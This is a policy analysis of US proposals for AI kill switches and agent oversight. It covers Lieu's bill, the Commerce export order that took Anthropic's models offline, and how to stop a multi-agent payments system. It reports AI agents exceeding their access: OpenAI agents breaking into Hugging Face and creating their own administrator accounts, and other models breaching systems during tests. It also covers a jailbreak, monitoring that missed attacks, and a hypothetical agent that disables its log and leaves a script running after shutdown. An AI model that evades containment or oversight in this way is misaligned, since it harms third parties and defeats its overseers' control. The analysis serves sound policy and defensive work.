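The best argument for this system is that it gives defenders a head start. A model that is good at finding security flaws can help a bank repair its software before criminals get a similar model, which a kill switch cannot do. According to Latham & Watkins' alert *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the 30 days run before the release to trusted partners. Officials would therefore see a model earlier than under a review tied to its public release.

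But the tests cover only hacking. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at cyberattacks. If officials found something alarming during the 30 days, the order would give them no new power to hold the model back.

The administration had considered a stricter approach. Some officials publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI," according to Tech Policy Press, and Mondaq reports that the 30-day window replaced a planned 90-day review. Trump planned to sign a broader order on May 21 but postponed it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that he postponed it after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders.

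Under the final text, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Agencies therefore cannot use that section to create a licensing system. But the clause does not ban licensing, and Congress could still require it.

A voluntary system can also put pressure on companies to take part. Mondaq expects that participation may become close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that refused could face national-security scrutiny and reputational damage. The threshold is classified, and a coalition was still asking Trump to publish the framework on September 9, in a letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). A developer under this pressure therefore has no published rule to check, or order to appeal.

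The administration used compulsion as well as cooperation in its first two weeks under the order. Lieu, arguing for his bill, recounts that on June 12 a Commerce Department export directive led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline.

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump described it as a way for the companies to "self-police." The accord deals with some of the same matters as the FRONTIER Act, but it has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment rather than a fine.

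### Competition with China and the call for a slowdown

The administration's main argument against mandatory rules is that they could slow American developers while Chinese developers kept going. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, made a similar case in September, saying that if the United States slowed down while others sped up, the result would be "someone else's AI," according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*.

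Competition with China is a good objection to a long pause. If a Chinese developer overtook its American rivals during a three-year pause, American law would no longer bind the company with the most capable models. The objection is much weaker against Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act. A developer could maintain a shutdown capability without delaying a release, and the government could order a shutdown only after an incident. The switch would take some engineers' time, but that is a small burden for a developer with at least $500 million in revenue.

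Another objection is that requiring kill switches could hurt sales abroad. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece, doubts that foreign governments will want to run American agents if American law requires a remote off switch. Europe is already developing alternatives to American technology.

Foreign customers already bear much of this risk, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut them off at any time. The federal government also recently caused a shutdown with its June directive. A statute with clear limits might reassure these customers more than the present arrangement does, but only modestly, because Lieu's draft gives them no right to challenge an order.

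The argument from competition became harder to make in September, when leaders of some competing AI companies called for a slower pace. Dario Amodei of Anthropic did so in an essay published on September 12, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, WLRN reported. Two days later, Trump responded by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy."

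Industry leaders have asked for regulation before. Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes, and its rivals complained that the law would protect its lead. This gives Trump some reason to suspect the executives' motives. But their motives do not show whether the danger is real, and an executive who sincerely feared the danger would also want a law that bound his competitors.

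Trump does not seem to object to off switches themselves. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes him saying that people will "always have something to stop them." He may disagree with Lieu only about whether the law should require off switches.

### Whether the switch would become a target

A person can support strict rules for AI and still oppose a mandatory kill switch, because an intruder could also use it to stop a system. In July 2026, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by lawyers and technologists, warned that the switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. It instead favored rigorous testing, security by design and resilience, the ability of a service to keep working when part of it fails.

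CyberScoop develops the point by comparing kill switches to the Clipper Chip, which the NSA designed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while giving the government a built-in way to read them. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. The article concedes that the comparison has limits, because the Clipper Chip put private messages at risk, whereas a kill switch would affect whether an AI system was available.

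In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the Clipper chip that let users keep its encryption while defeating the government's access. The flaw did not let strangers listen in. The equivalent for AI would be a kill switch that a model or its operator had quietly disabled, so that it failed in an emergency. Lieu's draft does not require anyone to test the switch, which makes such a failure easier to miss.

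Hijacking is still a danger. A criminal who stole the login of an employee who could stop inference for a whole model could threaten to take thousands of businesses offline unless the developer paid a ransom. Somebody could also forge an emergency order and hope that the staff, facing a possible fine of $20 million a day, would comply before checking it.

However, much of this danger exists without the bill. A developer that hosts a model must be able to stop it for repairs and updates, and an intruder can already target the people who can do this. Under the House draft, the Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order and the company's own staff would carry it out, so the government would not need its own access to the servers. Officials might still check compliance through telemetry or an inspection.

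For these reasons, CyberScoop's word "backdoor" is a misleading description of the bill. The extra risk comes mainly from the new process for issuing orders and from switches that companies might build in a hurry. The department could reduce that risk by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown and by setting up a secure channel for developers to confirm that an order is genuine.

### Services that depend on the model

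A shutdown order could work as intended and still hurt people. CyberScoop expects agents to become part of banking, power and water systems, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about businesses that build on a frontier model. If a hospital used a model to pick out urgent test results and the model stopped overnight, the staff would have to go through thousands of results by hand.

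Lieu replies that the present system is worse. He argues that when Commerce acted against Anthropic in June, it had "no graduated options" between doing nothing and a shutdown that affected people around the world. His bill would let the Secretary suspend a few accounts or slow a system down first. The Secretary would also have to weigh possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rule for developers.

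This reply is fair but incomplete, because the draft does not require developers to build most of the milder measures, including the fallback versions that hospitals and utilities would want. Those customers need their own plan anyway, because a model can also go offline through an ordinary fault or a developer's bankruptcy.

Dependence on an agent is also a reason to want a kill switch. The more a power company relies on an agent, the more damage the agent could do if it malfunctioned or an attacker took control of it.

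### Limiting what an agent can reach

Garrett Gross, a security executive at Portnox, does not object to a required switch but argues in SC Media that by the time anyone uses it, the agent has already acted. He thinks the real failure in the recent incidents was that agents had more access than anyone intended. Three Anthropic models, for example, got into the systems of three organizations during security evaluations. At Meta, an error in a test gave a model live internet access, and it breached another company.

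Gross wants companies to give each agent its own identity instead of a shared password. The company's systems would check every request against what the agent needed at that moment, and would automatically cut off access if the agent's behavior looked wrong. Portnox sells access-control products, so Gross has a commercial interest in this approach, but many security experts would recommend the same one.

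The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that short-lived credentials could help defend against AI agents. OpenAI's agents needed almost 13 hours to gain wide administrator access. If every credential they stole had expired after an hour, they would have had to keep stealing new ones, and each theft would have given Hugging Face another chance to notice. Short-lived credentials would also offer some protection against a foreign developer's agents, which an order from Homeland Security might never reach.

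But OpenAI had already tried to confine its agents, and they got out. Access controls are software, so a model that is good at finding software flaws may also be good at getting past them. Automatic cutoffs also depend on detecting bad behavior. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks over 10 trials. The monitoring missed 20 of them in every trial and caught only 8 every time. Separately, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

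Gross calls Lieu's bill "a reasonable insurance policy," and that seems right. Restricting an agent's access makes an incident less likely and limits the damage, while a switch is useful when those restrictions fail. Lieu's bill would ensure developers can suspend a customer's account, but it would not address the passwords and network permissions that other companies give agents.

### Standards for organizations that use agents

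The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, deals with those passwords and permissions. Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) gives September 9 as the date of introduction, though WLRN still listed the bill a week later among those awaiting formal introduction. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards, to explain how an organization can:

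- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on its systems;
- verify who built and who operates each one;
- monitor agents as they work, and detect data theft or hidden instructions meant to trick them;
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time.

The standards would also cover logs that nobody can secretly alter. Sabin (2026) reported in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* that NIST would have a year after enactment to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organizations. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents, according to Gottheimer's office.

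The bill leaves out a federal shutdown order but does address stopping agents. A contractor that followed the standards could cut an agent off from the contractor's own network. However, the agent's developer would have no duty to stop the model, and the agent could keep running elsewhere.

Gottheimer said that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country," according to IANS. That overstates what the bill does, because drivers must have a license. The comparison would be more accurate if the standards were mandatory for every company that ran agents on a network it shared with others.

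In the Hugging Face intrusion, the standards would probably have helped OpenAI more than the victim. Hugging Face's inventory would not have listed the intruding agents, and an agent using a stolen password can look like the customer it was stolen from. But OpenAI was slow to discover that its own agents were responsible. It might have found out much sooner with a complete inventory and reliable logs, if it had applied them to research tests as well as to products.

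The bill has support from Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell security or internet services and could gain business from the standards. The AI Policy Network supports both this bill and Lieu's, so not all supporters see the two as alternatives. Even critics of kill switches may find the one-year timeline optimistic, because CAISI, the government's AI testing center, has yet to finish its own security standards for agents, according to CyberScoop.

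A bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to assess companies that sell agents, Sabin reports. Verified agents could then use major online platforms on behalf of consumers, according to Crowell & Moring. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, has a more modest bill to help people report AI flaws voluntarily.

### Lawsuits against developers and operators

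Two other bills would create legal grounds for suing the developers and operators of AI agents that hack into systems, according to Crowell & Moring. Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, sponsor the AI Agent Accountability Act in the Senate, and Lori Trahan sponsors the CLAIM Act in the House. The operator is whoever runs the agent, which may be a customer of the company that developed the model.

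Existing criminal law may not fill this gap. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and Latham & Watkins warns companies that run agents to check their exposure. But the main federal hacking law generally requires intent, and a company whose agents broke into a system without instructions could deny that it intended the break-in. A civil lawsuit can succeed without proof of intent if the law allows it, so victims' chances of winning would depend heavily on whether they had to prove carelessness or only that the agent caused the damage.

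Liability could improve safety without requiring officials to approve each test. Suppose a poorly contained test has a 1% chance of causing $50 million in damage to other companies. A developer that must pay for the damage faces an expected cost of $500,000, so it should be willing to spend $200,000 on containment that removes the risk. Regulators would not need to know which containment method works best, because the developer would have a financial reason to find out.

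But if victims can identify the responsible company only one time in ten, the expected cost falls to $50,000 and the containment no longer pays for itself. Hugging Face could not identify the responsible company until OpenAI came forward. A liability law would therefore work better alongside good logs and a way to trace agents, which the Stop Rogue AI Act would encourage.

Liability works better for ordinary losses than for extreme ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) cites a report that Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, spent a user's money without permission. A refund or a small claim would settle that, with no need for a federal emergency order. But an agent might cause more damage than its developer could ever pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit would not reflect the full risk. Damages for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which did customers little harm, might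 also be too small to change how a very rich company runs its tests.

The AI LEAD Act, a broader liability bill, has been in the Senate since September 2025. The bill, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems, with separate provisions for developers and for the businesses that deploy their products. It would also set up a public registry of foreign AI providers, which should help American victims find someone to sue.

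People who oppose licensing may also resist large liability bills. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework, apparently the White House's, that would leave oversight to existing agencies and avoid open-ended liability. Under it, developers would not be liable for a third party's misuse of their tools. That principle would not protect OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was running its own agents.

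The sponsors of these bills may be open to shutdown powers. Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let Commerce suspend a model. Gottheimer and Lawler have proposed mandatory NSA reviews before release, and Hawley called for licensing in 2023. Some Republican leaders are also willing to go beyond voluntary commitments. WLRN reports that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Ted Cruz are working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill whose drafts would make companies legally responsible for reducing the harms of their models.

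### What AI companies have said

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed Trump's voluntary testing plan in June, according to Fortune (2026), but that does not mean they oppose mandatory rules. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said at the time that safety frameworks should continue to develop "through democratic institutions," which could include Congress. The executives' support for a slowdown in September was also compatible with many different laws.

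Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's November outline both accept that the government should sometimes be able to stop a model, but neither endorses Lieu's bill. A power to block models after testing might not cover a model already in use when its agents begin to misbehave.

Companies are building their own kill switches. Axios reports that OpenAI changed its emergency procedures after the Hugging Face incident. When its monitoring system raises an alarm about an agent, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." The software company Salesforce sells Agent Kill Switch, which can stop anything from a single request to a whole company's account and blocks the credentials an agent needs.

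These measures suggest that developers could meet at least part of a shutdown requirement without much difficulty. They are weaker evidence that the companies would accept a federal order. Under its procedure, OpenAI decides what counts as a false alarm, and it can change the 30-minute rule at any time.

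## Whether the government can already shut a model down

In June 2026 the federal government used an export control law to take two commercial AI models offline. The Commerce Department told Anthropic on a Friday evening that it needed a license before any foreigner could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and within hours nobody could use either. Ted Lieu concludes from this that the government needs a proper power to shut models down, but one could just as easily conclude that it already has that power.

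### The order against Anthropic

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same underlying abilities, and both are very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organizations and released Fable to the public on June 9 with safeguards against its use for hacking. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, or a way around those safeguards. They got Fable to identify vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit them, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

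The two sides still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In a Politico report cited by IAPP, a senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours." Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

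More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed Anthropic in an open letter. The company says that CAISI, Commerce's own testing center, later judged even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. This favors Anthropic's account, but the government has not published its evidence. The government may also have had another motive. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

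Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce's export-control bureau can use to tell one company, without public notice, that a particular export now requires a license. Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert said Commerce had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
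- An export regulation allows Commerce to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before sending the models abroad, transferring them between or within foreign countries, or releasing them to foreign nationals in the United States, including its own employees, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). He did not order a shutdown, and Americans in the United States could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no way to check every user's nationality in real time, and Spencer Fane says it had roughly 90 minutes to comply, so it disabled both models for everyone.

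The shutdown lasted 18 days and ended through negotiation. On June 26 Lutnick restored access to Mythos for a group of trusted partners, which Fortune (2026) put at more than 100 U.S. companies and federal agencies. He withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable began to return the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests.

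The order may have affected other developers too. On the day Lutnick partly lifted it, OpenAI said it was releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. OpenAI might have agreed without the order, but it had just seen the government impose one on a competitor that refused to hold back a model.

### Whether export law covers the use of a model

If someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the model's weights stay on the servers where it runs and only an answer crosses the border. The main legal dispute is whether that counts as an export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to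 give Commerce control over remote access, which suggests that many members thought Commerce lacked that power.

Commerce's best reply involves distillation, in which a developer asks another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If foreigners can copy a model's abilities this way, access to the model begins to look like a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation with reverse engineering ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes recover a finished program's source code, yet Commerce's rule on releases to foreigners inside the country does not cover finished programs. The comparison is good, but a court might decide that distilling a model is easier and more dangerous than reverse engineering a program.

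The order was also much broader than one of its legal grounds, the military-intelligence regulation, which concerns particular countries. Lutnick's license requirement applied to every foreigner, including Canadians.

On June 18, four House members wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the statute's requirements for interagency review and public notice, whether it had tested comparable models, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Lieu and Jay Obernolte signed the letter five weeks before they introduced their competing bills. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required.

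No court ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Spencer Fane represented Legion, so its criticism of the order is not neutral.

### Rozenshtein's argument and the case that existing law worked

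Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, thought the order had a plausible legal basis. His main complaint in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), which Lawfare published three days after the order, was that the government had used a very strong power without a standard for when to use it.

His argument depends on what Commerce was trying to control. Export law fits the model's weights best, but controlling them would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. It would mainly shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem. Commerce could instead try to control dangerous answers, because export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items such as hacking tools. To justify a broader ban on all foreign access, Commerce would have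 to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers, which was the point the two sides disputed.

Rozenshtein also worried about favoritism. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether officials were responding to a danger or punishing a company they disliked. Rozenshtein concluded that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must provide "meaningful standards and a defined process."

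The way the dispute ended supports him. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The Center for Data Innovation warns that companies may be less open about vulnerabilities if disclosing them can lead to a recall. That would be bad, since the government learned about this jailbreak from another company.

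Existing law arguably worked. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) points out that export controls have long covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. Officials acted three days after Fable's release, obtained a better filter and restored access in less than three weeks, without a new agency or a long rulemaking. A formal process might also have made it harder to let trusted partners back in first.

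This shows convincingly that the government can act quickly, but less convincingly that it has the power to shut a model down, because the order worked partly by accident. Anthropic went offline worldwide because it could not separate foreigners from Americans. A developer that had already verified its users' nationality could have complied and kept serving Americans. Every large developer now has a reason to build such a system, so the next order of this kind might not shut anything down.

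Export law would have been even less useful against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running its research model internally. Commerce could perhaps have barred foreign employees from working with the model, but American employees could have continued the test. An agent copying its own weights to a server abroad would look much more like an export, but a license requirement would not bring the copy back.

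### Other federal powers

Several other laws could reach part of the problem. They differ mainly in whom they bind and what has to happen before anyone can use them:

| Power | Whom it binds | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | People and companies under U.S. jurisdiction, in dealings that involve a foreign interest | The president declares a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad |
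| Defense Production Act | Companies whose goods or services the government needs | A need connected with national defense |
| CISA emergency directives | Federal civilian agencies | A substantial threat to an agency's information security |
| Court injunctions | The defendants, and anyone who knows of the order and acts with them | A lawsuit with a valid legal claim, usually involving harm that money cannot repair |
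| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Anyone who breaks into a computer | Generally, intentional access without permission |

The emergency economic powers are the basis for most American sanctions. They fit online services better than export law does, because the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the statute protects "informational materials," which may include a model's answers. The powers are more useful against foreign developers. In 2024, for example, Commerce relied on an emergency order under this law to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. The powers would be hard to use against an American company whose agent was misbehaving at home, because the threat would not come from abroad.

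The Defense Production Act mainly helps the government get things made. It lets the president put defense orders ahead of other customers' orders and allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. An administration might try to stop a model by stretching the act to claim the computing power it runs on. But the developer could move the model to other servers, and would have a good argument that Congress never intended this use. The act is better suited to gathering information. In 2023, President Biden issued an order that used it to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

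In January 2024, CISA gave federal civilian agencies about 48 hours to disconnect remote-access products made by the software company Ivanti because hackers were exploiting flaws in them. It could also order these agencies to disconnect an AI agent from their networks, but it has no such power over private networks.

The Pentagon's power over its suppliers is similarly limited, because a government boycott can cost a company a lot of business without stopping its models. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in the dispute over military uses. MeriTalk (2026) reports that a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's restrictions, while an appeals court in Washington declined to halt them in a separate case. On February 28, during the wider dispute, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's U.S. store.

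Courts come closest to having a general power to stop an agent, and they have also stopped software directly. In 2011 the Justice Department sued 13 unnamed defendants over Coreflood, a program that had infected huge numbers of computers and was stealing financial information. A federal judge let the government replace the servers controlling the program and send infected machines in the United States a command to stop running it. A court could perhaps approve something similar for programs that an AI agent had left on other people's machines, if investigators could find a way to control those programs.

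However, a judge cannot stop an agent just because it seems dangerous. The Coreflood case rested on fraud and illegal interception of communications, and an agent looking for test answers may commit neither. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In a 2021 settlement, it required the photo company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models built from users' photos, but that remedy depended on allegations that the company had misled its customers.

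A hacking victim can also ask for an injunction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But Hugging Face did not know whom to sue until July 20, and OpenAI could have denied that it intended the break-in.

That defense would weaken once a company knew what was happening. If officials had warned OpenAI during the attack and it had let the agents continue, prosecutors could have argued that it now intended the access. Prosecutors could also ask a judge for a warrant to seize servers as evidence, though this might disrupt other customers and would not stop copies elsewhere. Criminal law therefore gives companies a strong reason to stop an agent after a warning, but it does not let an official order them to do so.

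### What the new bills would add

Which gap matters most depends on the kind of danger. If an American developer's agent is already out of control in the United States, the main gap is that no official has a clear legal power to order the developer to stop it without proving in court that some other law was violated. Both Lieu's bill and the FRONTIER Act would create such a power, although neither would clearly have covered the Hugging Face attack.

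The government already has a way to shut down a model that could be dangerous in foreign hands, though its legality is doubtful and the process is unfair to developers. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules for public comment and court review of agency action, so Legion had to make the harder argument that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority altogether. The new bills would set deadlines for the government to answer developers and would let developers go to court.

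A requirement that developers be able to comply with a shutdown order matters less for a model that runs only on servers its developer controls. Anthropic switched off two models in an evening without any such requirement. However, it could not switch them off selectively, an ability Lieu's bill would require. The bill does not require an inventory of a model's copies, so it would do less for a company like OpenAI, which had trouble finding every version of its research model.

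A new process would also help only if officials had to use it. Lieu's bill probably would not cover a case like Fable's, so Commerce would still turn to export law. The FRONTIER Act's exclusive emergency procedure applies only to catastrophic risk, but Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could avoid that procedure by giving the same reason.

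## What a kill switch for an AI agent would have to stop

Anthropic could take two models offline in an evening because it only had to stop serving them. An agent is harder to switch off, because some of its parts may run on machines that the developer doesn't control. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it "dangerously unclear" what a switch would shut off.

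### An agent halfway through a job

Ted Lieu's first example of what AI systems now do is executing financial transactions, according to CFO Dive. Suppose, then, that a payments company has put an agent to work on 400 supplier invoices of $5,000 each. A lead agent plans the job and has started three sub-agents. All four use the same open-weight model, but not the same copy of it:

- The lead agent and a checking agent, which compares each invoice with delivery records, run on Cloud A. They use the developer's own inference service.
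- A payment agent, which sends instructions to the bank, runs on Cloud B. It uses a copy of the model that Cloud B hosts under an agreement with the developer.
- A ledger agent, which records the payments, runs on chips that the company rents from Cloud B. It uses a copy that the company downloaded and fine-tuned.

By 3 p.m. the checking agent has approved 260 invoices and the payment agent has paid 212 of them. The ledger shows only 200 payments because the payment agent reports in batches of 20 and is partway through the next batch.

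The lead agent has also written a short script that will run on Cloud B at 6 p.m. and pay every invoice the ledger lists as unpaid. The script doesn't use the model. It has a copy of the payment agent's access token, a string of characters that the bank accepts in place of a password.

Then the lead agent switches off its log, and the company stops all four agents at once. At 6 p.m., three hours after the agents were stopped, the script finds 200 unpaid invoices in the ledger and sends $1 million. Twelve of those payments, worth $60,000, are duplicates. Another 140, worth $700,000, are for invoices that the checking agent never approved. Only the remaining 48 payments should have gone out.

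### Where a stop can act

The company, the bank, the developer and Cloud B can each stop something, but most of these stops leave the script running:

| Stop | Who can carry it out | What keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Block one payment | The company or the bank | All four agents and the script |
| End the lead agent's session | The company | The three sub-agents and the script |
| End all four sessions | The company | The script |
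| Cancel the bank token | The bank, usually at the company's request | All four agents, but with no way to pay anyone |
| Suspend the company's account with the developer | The developer | The payment agent, the ledger agent and the script |
| Stop the developer's inference service | The developer | The same three, though every other customer of the service loses access |
| Stop Cloud B's copy of the model | Cloud B | The lead, checking and ledger agents and the script |
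| Delete the downloaded copy | The company | The lead, checking and payment agents and the script |
| Switch off the rented chips | Cloud B | The lead, checking and payment agents and the script |

Blocking a single payment is the most precise stop. It works well when a simple rule can identify the bad action in advance, such as a payment to an account whose details changed yesterday. But the agent only gets an error message and may then split the payment in two or try a different tool.

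Ending the lead agent's session doesn't necessarily end the sub-agents, because each can have its own loop and queue of work. To stop the whole group, the harness needs a list of everything the agents have started, and the agents must be unable to start anything that isn't on it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have evaded such a list, because they had improvised their own message board and created their own administrator accounts.

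Suspending the developer's account would stop the checking agent but not the payment agent, which would pay the 48 approved invoices left in its queue with nothing supervising it. The ledger would then be accurate, with 260 payments, and at 6 p.m. the script would send $700,000 for the 140 invoices that nobody had checked.

Canceling the bank token is the best single stop here because it works against both the payment agent and the script, wherever the model runs. But a canceled token may keep working for up to an hour or so at some services, because they accept any unexpired token with a valid signature without checking with the issuer. And the company can cancel only the tokens it knows about, while an agent with enough access can issue new ones to itself or its sub-agents.

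### Why a sudden halt can make things worse

A database usually handles interruptions by grouping changes into a single transaction. If the power fails halfway, the database undoes the whole group. The payments company can't do this because the bank's records and the company's ledger are separate systems, and cutting off the agents can't recall money that has already left. A sudden stop at 3 p.m. leaves the two records 12 payments apart. The script then makes duplicate payments because of that mismatch, and so would a restarted agent that relied on the ledger.

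The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines makes a useful distinction between an immediate cut in power and a controlled stop, in which the machine keeps its power until it has come to rest. A saw might need the immediate cut, but a crane holding a steel beam would drop it if the power were cut, unless the crane had a brake that works without power.

One objection to a controlled stop is that it gives a dangerous agent more time. If the payment agent is sending money to a thief, letting it finish the batch costs $5,000 for every extra payment. Asking the agent to tidy up also assumes that it will cooperate, which is doubtful if it has just switched off its log.

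Both problems mostly go away if ordinary software and people do the tidying up, and if they block the dangerous actions before anything else. In the example, the company could do the following:

1. Have the bank reject any new payment that uses the token.
2. Delete the 6 p.m. job.
3. End all four sessions, keep their records and cancel every other credential.
4. Compare the bank's list of payments with the ledger and add the missing 12.
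5. Pay the 48 approved invoices by hand and check the other 140.

The payments would stop as fast as in an abrupt halt, but nobody would be paid twice. This is easier if each invoice has a unique reference, assigned in advance, that the bank checks, because the bank can then refuse a second payment for the same invoice even when the ledger is wrong.

This approach works less well when stopping the action is dangerous. If an agent is adjusting the cooling in a chemical plant, blocking its next instruction may cause an accident. In such cases, the safe course is to hand control to a simpler system or a person.

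### What existing tools can do

Companies can already buy or build many of these stops. One example is Agent Kill Switch from MuleSoft, Salesforce's software-integration business. Going by Salesforce's description, the payments company could use it to block the bank token and end the agents' sessions from one place, if it had connected everything to the tool. But such a tool can only control what passes through it. The company would have to connect the ledger agent, which runs on rented chips, and the script, which runs by itself, and it may not know that the script exists.

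Cloud software also has a standard way to combine a controlled stop with a deadline. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, responds to an operator's stop command by first sending the program a signal to shut down. If the program is still running after a grace period, 30 seconds by default, Kubernetes forces it to end. An agent's harness could use the same method, with a longer grace period for a job such as moving a database. A forced stop would still leave the 12 missing payments, but it would not depend on the agent's cooperation.

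An effective kill switch for an AI agent would use mostly ordinary technology. Getting several companies to use it together is harder, and the wording of a law matters for that coordination.

### How five laws and bills define the stop

California's SB 1047 was the first of these to reach a governor. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting mainly that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. The rule in Europe's AI Act is in Article 14, on human oversight. The table compares both with the three federal bills.

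| Law or bill | Who must act | What must stop | Modified versions | Copies that others hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Training and operation of a covered model | Included if the developer controls them | Not included |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The provider builds the stop; a person overseeing the system uses it | One high-risk AI system in use | No separate rule | No separate rule |
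| AI Kill Switch Act (draft) | A covered company, on an order from Homeland Security | Inference, user access, particular accounts or the whole "technology" | No rule | No rule |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer and those acting with it, on an order from Commerce | Development, release or internal use of a named model, in whole or part | Included unless the order says otherwise | Included only if the order binds the holder |
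| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Whoever receives an order from the new department | A dangerous system, which the department can have disconnected, modified or disabled | Unclear | Included in the ban on superintelligence |

A $2 million set of invoices would be too small to trigger most of these powers. But if each power did apply at 3 p.m., the results would differ a lot.

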